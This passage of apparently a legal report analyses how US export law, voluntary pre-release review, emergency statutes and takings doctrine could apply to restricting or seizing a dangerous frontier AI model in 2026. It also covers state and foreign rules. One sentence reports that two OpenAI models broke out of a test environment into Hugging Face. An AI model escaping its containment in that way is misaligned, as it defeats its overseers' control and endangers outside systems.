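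A court challenge might depend on whether weights are technology or software. Showing them to a foreign engineer in Virginia is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are software in machine-readable form, like object code. Sending them abroad would be an export in either case. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025 under entry 4E091 (the "E" denotes technology), but that entry no longer exists. No court appears to have decided the question.

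Excluding foreign staff can also be counterproductive. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The department seems to have recognised this in June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks into the Mythos 5 restriction.

Export law does not plainly forbid the remaining employees to use the model. A US citizen who runs it in Virginia sends nothing abroad and releases nothing to a foreign person. The rules on in-country transfers apply only within foreign countries. The 2018 Act lets officials control some activities of Americans themselves, such as supporting foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, but not writing the company's own code. A licence requirement also does not oblige the company to give the government a copy of the weights.

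The June order cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. An employer with 300 staff could sort them in an afternoon, so it could comply with such an order and keep running the model internally, with all the risks that involves. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so from inside a test environment, and a ban on foreign staff would not have stopped them.

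## Pre-release review that is called voluntary

Two weeks after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, OpenAI held one back at the administration's request. Officials describe federal review before release as voluntary, and no federal statute requires developers to submit models for it. The review rests on an executive order, an unpublished framework and agreements with the Commerce Department. Its force depends mostly on what developers expect to happen if they refuse.

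### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

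The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, so some officials know about models that the public has never heard of.

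The agreements' obligations are harder to determine because neither side appears to have published the texts. NIST's announcements mention no power to delay a release and no penalty for a company that keeps a model from the testers. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend and is often unenforceable in court. The test-case company could decline to sign one, and if it did sign, it could probably still release its model against the testers' advice.

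### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models meet it after consulting other officials.
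2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

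The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to partners, which may be long before the public gets it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but had no skill at hacking would not meet it.

The test-case model would very likely qualify, since it can attack power stations and waterworks. But the government's access depends on a planned release. In variants A and C, where the company keeps the model to itself, the 30-day period never begins, and officials can see the model only if the company invites them.

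The order's best-known promise is in Section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, although the government's benchmark could serve as the foundation for one.

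Section 3(c) promises only that the order itself creates no licensing power. Officials can still use powers that Congress has given them elsewhere. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue an official for breaking the promise. As Just Security points out, the President could not have created a licensing system without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

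The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order might in practice become a requirement, because the review period, the tier of trusted partners and a clearinghouse for sharing software flaws "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 bars companies from disabling or secretly altering the military's AI systems. It relies on the government's power as a customer. It protects the military's access to models it already uses, but it cannot oblige a company with no government contract to hand over a model. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon still has a commercial reason to accept such terms, and perhaps to cooperate with reviewers.

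### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June 2026, and showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it launched only a limited preview for a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could. Both statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

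Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials received a list but had no veto. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, says the government vetted the partners, and quotes OpenAI's objection to making such a process "the long-term default".

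Axios reported on 8 July, according to Conner, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted about two weeks. Neither side appears to have explained what the government learned in that time or what would have happened if it had disliked the results.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from 17 July, cited two people who said that officials now choose which companies can use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice through their own partner programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve AI releases from private companies. The denial could be accurate in a narrow sense if officials choose only the early users and never formally sign off on a launch, but it is hard to reconcile with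 a "green light".

The request also came in June, before the executive order's framework was finished, so OpenAI had no agreed time limit to rely on and no rules to judge the request against.

### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The executive order does not require the framework to be published.

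What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that:

- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term;
- it excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release;
- during the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it;
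- officials from several parts of the administration take part.

The exclusion of open models is the strangest of these. In variant B, the test-case company wants to release its model. The review would apply if the company sold access through its own servers, where it could still withdraw the model if a problem emerged. But the framework apparently would not apply if it published the weights for anyone to download, which nobody could undo. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening open-source developers, but the exclusion leaves out the releases that most need a check beforehand.

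Axios' sources did not make clear whether the limits on employees' access apply to the government's employees or the developer's. If they apply to the developer's, a review could interrupt internal use for a month. The text of the executive order does not mention such an interruption.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to secret criteria, which a company cannot try to meet if it has never seen them. Export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. She proposes the same division for AI, with a public threshold for computing power or capability so that developers know when to expect a review. A developer might train its model to stay just below the threshold, but officials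 can revise it.

Keeping the framework secret limits how far officials can enforce it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, if an agency should have published a general rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but did not, it cannot use the rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. A company that was not at the August meeting could therefore object if an agency penalised it for ignoring the framework. That objection would not work against an export control letter, which has its own legal basis.

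Five senators asked the administration about the framework in a letter of 3 August and do not appear to have received a public answer. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and does not appear to have been published since.

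On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) described a reported request to keep models from the UK's testers until US systems were secure. Two years earlier, the Commerce Department had planned to work closely with those testers on its safety feedback. The order leaves room for such a request because it does not define "trusted partner", and nobody outside the process knows whether an allied government can be one.

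### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor and puts a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not make a release depend on the auditor's findings.

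The accord could improve the handling of models that never leave the company because it covers training as well as deployment, but it gives the government no new power to inspect them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks its public commitments, much as it can when a published safety policy misleads customers. But the institute complains that the accord leaves companies unsure when the government may intervene and with what tools.

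At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including ways that use agencies' existing powers. It must also report within 120 days, or about 1 February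 2027, on what role the government should have in overseeing AI. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the group first met in late October and is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

Trump created the group in a social media post, which gives it no authority over private companies. It can coordinate agencies that have such authority, and a company that receives a request from Clayton will know that. On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order did not give the group authority over companies either.

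### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company by warning about a model's dangers, criticising a planned launch or asking for a delay. But the First Amendment forbids them from using threats to suppress speech.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission, created to protect young people from objectionable reading, sent a book distributor lists of titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about them. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone itself, but the distributor withdrew the listed books to avoid trouble. The Court held the scheme unconstitutional despite its polite wording. It still allowed officials to consult informally with a business if their real purpose is to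 help it comply with a valid law.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because it advocated for gun rights. It alleged that she offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer helped. The Court ruled unanimously that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The test is whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether the message mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

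Winning on this point does not guarantee a remedy. After *Vullo* was sent back, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly forbidden what she was accused of doing. Outsiders must also link their harm to the government's pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue over federal pressure they blamed for the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the harm. A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would need to show that OpenAI would have provided access sooner without the pressure. Altman's statement would be good evidence of that.

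### Applying the test to GPT-5.6

The government had power over OpenAI, and much more than the commission had in *Bantam Books*. On 26 June the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, and BIS could have sent OpenAI a similar letter without notice. Even if such a letter were legally weak, OpenAI would have had to comply or risk prosecution while challenging it.

It is less certain whether officials conveyed a threat. The wording of their request is not public, and OpenAI has not described any warning. The argument therefore depends on context, especially what had just happened to Anthropic. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours. Anthropic denies that it refused to cooperate, but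 a competitor could easily conclude that an order might follow an official's request. This is still weaker evidence of a threat than the notices in *Bantam Books*, which mentioned prosecution to their recipient.

OpenAI clearly did not want the limited launch. It also said that accepting it was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, which suggests it thought the administration could block that access. But OpenAI had chosen to brief the government, and it already restricted its cybersecurity model to selected users. It may have thought a short delay was sensible, or good for its relationship with a large customer. Neither reason would make the request unlawful.

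The claim would also have to involve speech. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether weights are speech at all. Officials seem to have worried about hacking, not about any opinion the model might express, whereas Vullo allegedly targeted the NRA for its views. If a court treated GPT-5.6 as a product with dangerous functions, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would not apply. OpenAI would then have to argue that officials had exceeded their statutory powers, which is difficult without a formal order.

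Conner argues that the whole arrangement amounts to licensing, even though no single step does, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Other developers saw from the order against Anthropic what could happen if they refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, likewise called the executive order a de facto involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". Conner also worries that officials acting in secret could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or delay a company while a rival in which the President's family had invested went ahead. He offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

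The same facts can also support the view that the cooperation was genuine. Congress has given nobody the power to license models, the executive order disclaims any such power, and OpenAI faced no legal penalty for launching openly. The delay was short, and the leading developers helped shape the framework and accepted it in August. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A government that learns of a serious hacking risk should be able to ask for two weeks to repair its own systems.

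Conner better describes what happened in June and July, because OpenAI wanted to launch and waited until officials agreed. In one respect the arrangement was worse for the company than a licence, since a licensing statute would normally give it published criteria and a decision it could appeal. Even so, OpenAI would probably have lost a First Amendment case, because there was no known threat and real doubt about whether speech was involved. It also had little reason to sue once it could launch.

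A later request could be easier to challenge. When Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council. If officials now asked the test-case company to delay its launch in variant B, it could cite both that statement and the July testimony in which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, publicly warned of consequences for developers who skip the review. OpenAI had no such warning to cite in June. The test-case company would do well to ask for the request in writing, with the name of the official, the legal authority and the consequences of declining.

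## Emergency orders, seizure and compensation

In variant C, the test-case company runs its model internally and the government wants the company to switch it off or hand it over. Neither export controls nor pre-release review would stop the American staff from using the model, so officials would turn to laws that Congress wrote for wars and national emergencies. None of these laws clearly lets the president stop an American company from using its own model, and the power best suited to seizing one expired in 1953.

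### Whether the Defense Production Act is in force

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer private industry for national defence. Congress passed it during the Korean War and must keep renewing most of it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension is in H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text on GovInfo moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to deal with the many deadlines falling on 11 December through a large year-end package, another stopgap into early 2027, or both.

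During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot award new priority contracts under it, but they can arguably place new orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few sections never expire. These cover matters such as voluntary agreements between companies and the review of foreign investment, and would not let officials stop a model.

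The original Act had seven parts, called titles, and three remain. Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials urgently needed for national defence, provided he paid for them and could not get them any other way. Congress let Title II expire in 1953.

Recent administrations have used the Act mainly to finance and organise production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has supported coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act so that munitions makers could solve supply problems together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, but his department instead designated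 the company a supply-chain risk. Variant C may require using the Act to prevent supply rather than compel it.

### Priority orders, allocation and compelled information

Title I lets the government require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before other work. BIS administers the regulations, which rate each such contract DO or DX. A DX order takes priority over a DO order, and both take priority over ordinary business. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can get a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

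Officials who wanted the weights could place a rated order for a copy. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A model that has never left the company fits this exception. A developer that had given partners access would have a weaker case, though it could argue that it had supplied a service, not the weights. The exception is not in the statute, so the Commerce Department could try to remove it by changing the regulations.

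Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. The Congressional Research Service paper *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) states that using Title I requires a finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings only when officials control a material's general distribution in the market, so an order to one company about one model might not need them.

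Addressing the test-case model's danger would easily fall within the Act's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" over the years and that it now includes the protection of critical infrastructure. Under federal guidance, officials can use priorities and allocations powers against cyberattacks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

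The power with a record in AI is section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report three things:

- how they trained the models and secured the training;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- how the models performed in tests that simulated attacks or misuse.

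The Commerce Department had begun demanding such reports by late January 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the statute it relied on stayed in force.

The Institute for Law & AI considered the use of section 705 lawful but unusual. BIS had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of defence industries, whereas the 2023 order required continuous reports in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on American businesses.

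In variant C, officials could use section 705 to demand the company's test report and security records. They might also argue that the weights count as information. That argument seems weak, because the section exists to help officials administer the Act and study industry, and they can study a model's capabilities without owning a copy. Even the 2023 order required companies to disclose who held the weights, not to hand them over.

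### Whether a power to direct production includes a power to forbid it

Critics of the 2023 order's reporting rule said that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI called this objection legally dubious. The rule did not stop anyone from building or running a model, so the objection has more force against an order to switch one off.

Officials would have some legal support. Under the Act's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop making an item, or prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities. There is also a wartime precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board used allocation powers much like those in Title I to order most American gold mines to close.

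The board closed the mines because it wanted their workers and machinery for copper and other metals that the war effort needed. Allocation means moving something scarce to a more important use. The current regulations allow it only if priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defence, or if those orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. Switching off the test-case model because it is dangerous would not relieve a shortage.

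Computing power, however, is scarce. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways officials could try to turn Title I into a partial licensing system. They could allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute considers either step unprecedented and unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made, never to restrict production.

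In variant C, the government could place a rated order with the cloud company for the servers in Virginia. If the Pentagon really needed them, the order would probably be valid, and the model would stop running there as a side effect. The AI company could then look for other servers. If the Pentagon left the machines idle, a judge might well conclude that the order was a disguised ban.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would make such orders harder to issue. The Congressional Research Service reports that it would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by August.

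### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most US economic sanctions, suits variant C better because it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of property. But the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

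Courts rarely question the declaration itself, but the foreign source of the threat is harder to show here because an American company built the model and runs it in Virginia. Officials could point to foreign spies who might steal the weights, but that risk would better justify demanding tighter security than ending internal use.

Whether there is a foreign interest depends on how the company raised its money and what it has promised to whom. Foreign shareholders may not be enough, because in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) the Supreme Court repeated the ordinary rule that shareholders do not own a corporation's assets. Officials could answer that sanctions rules define an interest broadly, to include indirect ones. They would have a better case if a foreign bank held the weights as security for a loan, or a foreign partner had a contractual right to use the model. A company with neither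 arrangement could reasonably argue that the statute does not apply.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order against Anthropic found that emergency powers would have been an even weaker basis for it than export law. The essay considered Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. But that order was about imports, and using it depends on identifying particular countries or people as adversaries. The essay also notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Emergency law can therefore reach a sanctioned foreigner's remote access to a model, but a model kept inside the company has no such customers.

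IEEPA also bars the president from restricting imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on this ground. The exemption would help the company little in variant C, because American staff who run a model in Virginia import and export nothing. It might help in variant B, where the company wants to publish. The Treasury has long read the exemption as protecting only works that already exist, so it would be more likely to cover finished weights than answers the model has not yet written. No court appears to have decided whether weights are informational materials.

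IEEPA also limits officials' ability to keep the weights, because an ordinary order freezes property without changing who owns it. The statute allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack or helped with them. The 2026 war with Iran might satisfy the hostilities condition, but the clause would still not cover an American developer's weights.

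### What the tariff ruling implies

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the statute never mentions tariffs or duties and that no earlier president had used it to impose them. The dissenters found it odd that a president could ban imports but not take the milder step of taxing them.

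Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to grant a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

The ruling leaves intact the powers that IEEPA spells out. If there is a real foreign threat and a foreign interest in the weights, an order to stop using them would rest on the words "prohibit" and "use", without a broad reading of "regulate". The ruling does more to weaken a broad reading of the Defense Production Act, where officials would have to interpret "allocate" as authorizing a safety ban, and no president has used the Act that way.

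Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine would require new legislation before agencies could restrict AI models, though emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. Their argument is convincing for a permanent licensing system but less so for one order against one model, which might not be important enough to trigger the doctrine. The government would also argue that courts should apply the doctrine less strictly to national security. Only three justices endorsed the doctrine in the tariff case, so the company would do better to rely on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words.

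### An order to seize the weights

A president might order officials to take the weights without relying on any particular statute. President Truman did much the same with the steel mills in 1952, when a strike threatened production. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown*.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. It sorts presidential acts into three categories:

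| What Congress has done | The president's power |
|---|---|
| Authorised the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" |
| Shown that it is against the act | At its "lowest ebb", resting on the president's own constitutional powers alone |

Officials who claimed that Congress had authorised the seizure would need to cite a statute, possibly section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them, in return for fair compensation. A similar law applies when the country is at war or close to it. If the Pentagon wanted to use the test-case model, it could order a copy and threaten to take over the facility, but it would have to persuade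 a court that weights are "articles or materials" and that rented servers are the company's plant. Section 18 would not suit officials who wanted to shut the model down, because it lets them take over a plant to keep it producing.

Officials could instead argue that Congress has been silent, since no statute mentions seizing model weights. The argument would be most persuasive in a sudden crisis. If the model had escaped its test environment and was attacking waterworks, few judges would object to officials cutting the power to the servers. The argument weakens as time passes and Congress has a chance to act. It would hardly justify holding the weights for six months if the company had the model under control.

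The company would reply that Congress opposes such seizures. It let the requisition power in Title II expire, limited confiscation under IEEPA to certain foreigners, and set out a procedure in section 18. Similarly, Jackson put Truman's seizure in the weakest category because Congress had passed other laws for taking property and settling strikes, and Truman had bypassed them. The government could answer that Congress did not forbid seizures by letting a law expire. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld a presidential settlement of claims against Iran that no statute exactly covered, because Congress had long accepted such settlements. But there is no comparable tradition of seizing American software. Outside a sudden crisis, the company therefore has the stronger argument, and the president would have to rely on his role as commander-in-chief, which did not justify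 the steel seizure even though the country was at war.

### When the government must pay

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful. A company with a large claim would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If officials had no authority to take the weights, the company could ask another court to order the weights returned, as the steel companies did with their mills.

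Trade secrets count as property when deciding whether the government owes compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which the agency could use or disclose when considering other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking, but only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. A developer that gives officials its test reports therefore has a much stronger claim if it first obtains a promise to keep them secret.

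In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. The case involved raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop under a price-support scheme. Servers and disks clearly fall under this rule. It is less clear that a copied file does, because the company still has the original. But in *Monsanto*, the Court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret, so a forced copy should require some payment too.

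A temporary seizure also counts as a taking. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made the government pay for one mine's losses from a wage increase the government had imposed. The mine's own managers had run it throughout the seizure. The test-case company could therefore have a claim even if its own engineers kept working on the model under government orders.

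A ban on release is different, because the company keeps the weights and officials gain no use of them. Courts usually judge such regulation by the three factors in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which upheld the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- how much the rule costs the owner;
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
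- what kind of action the government has taken.

Owners seldom win under this test. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court denied compensation to traders who were barred by federal law from selling artefacts containing eagle feathers, because they could still keep and display the artefacts. A company barred from releasing its model could likewise keep using it.

An owner ordered to stop using an unreleased model internally can neither sell it nor run it. The closest comparison is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), in which the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines closed by a wartime order, because the government had never occupied, used or taken possession of the mines. By that reasoning, the government might owe nothing for keeping a model idle for six months, but could owe a great deal for using it over the same period.

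### What six months of a model might be worth

Suppose that the test-case model cost $2 billion to train and that the company expected it to earn $300 million a month through products its staff would build with it. The government lawfully takes the weights, keeps the company from using them for six months and then returns them. By then rivals have better models, and this one is worth $300 million. Suppose also that running the model would have cost the company $100 million a month. A customer would have paid $120 million a month for exclusive use, and a copy for shared use would have cost $20 million a month. These figures are all invented, and the calculations ignore interest.

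| Measure of loss | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | The amount spent | $2 billion |
| Lost revenue | 6 × $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| Lost profit | 6 × ($300 million − $100 million) | $1.2 billion |
| Rent for exclusive use | 6 × $120 million | $720 million |
| Fee for a shared copy | 6 × $20 million | $120 million |

Training costs are the wrong measure of compensation because a court asks what the owner lost, and the company got its model back. Revenue overstates the loss because it doesn't subtract the costs the company saved. Courts are also reluctant to award lost profits, which are speculative for a new product. The usual measure for a temporary seizure is rent, so a court would probably start at $720 million. The shared-copy fee would be the better starting point if officials had copied the weights and let the company keep using them.

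*Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) could considerably raise the compensation owed for a seized model. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years, during which the owner could not serve its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed rent for the plant and compensation for any lasting loss in the value of the customer routes. A developer's lead over its rivals is similar, since it can disappear while the government holds the model.

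How much that adds depends on when rivals would have caught up without the seizure. Logan Graham's estimate for Mythos Preview was six to 18 months, and the two ends of that range give very different results:

- **Eighteen months:** the company would still have had a year's lead when it got the model back. At $200 million profit a month, that lead was worth $2.4 billion. Subtracting the $300 million that the model is still worth leaves a lasting loss of $2.1 billion, for a total of $2.82 billion with the rent.
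- **Six months:** rivals would have overtaken the model anyway. The seizure caused no lasting loss, and the company gets only the $720 million in rent.

The government would surely argue for a six-month period. It would also argue that dangerous property is worth less than its owner claims. A buyer who knew the model could disable power stations would pay less for it, because a lawful rule might soon prohibit its use. If the buyer put the chance of such a ban at one half for the whole period, the rent might fall to $360 million.

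Officials might go further and argue they owe nothing, because nobody has a right to keep a public danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. If officials deleted the test-case weights while foreign hackers were copying them, *Caltex* would give the government a good defence.

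The defence would be much weaker if an agency used the model. In the Manila case, the government had paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army used or destroyed, and disputed only the claim for the terminals. If the Pentagon spent the six months using the test-case model to find flaws in its own networks, its lawyers could hardly argue that the model was too dangerous to have any lawful value.

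## What US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China require before release

No federal law routinely requires developers to report a dangerous model. Three US states and the European Union do, within limits. The United Kingdom and China rely mostly on broader powers over inventions, investment, exports and state secrets. The same four questions apply to each jurisdiction: what event brings a model under the law, what the developer must report, whether an authority can restrict the model, and what protects the developer. The test case is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that does business in all these places.

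### Three state laws on one pattern

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), this law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later.

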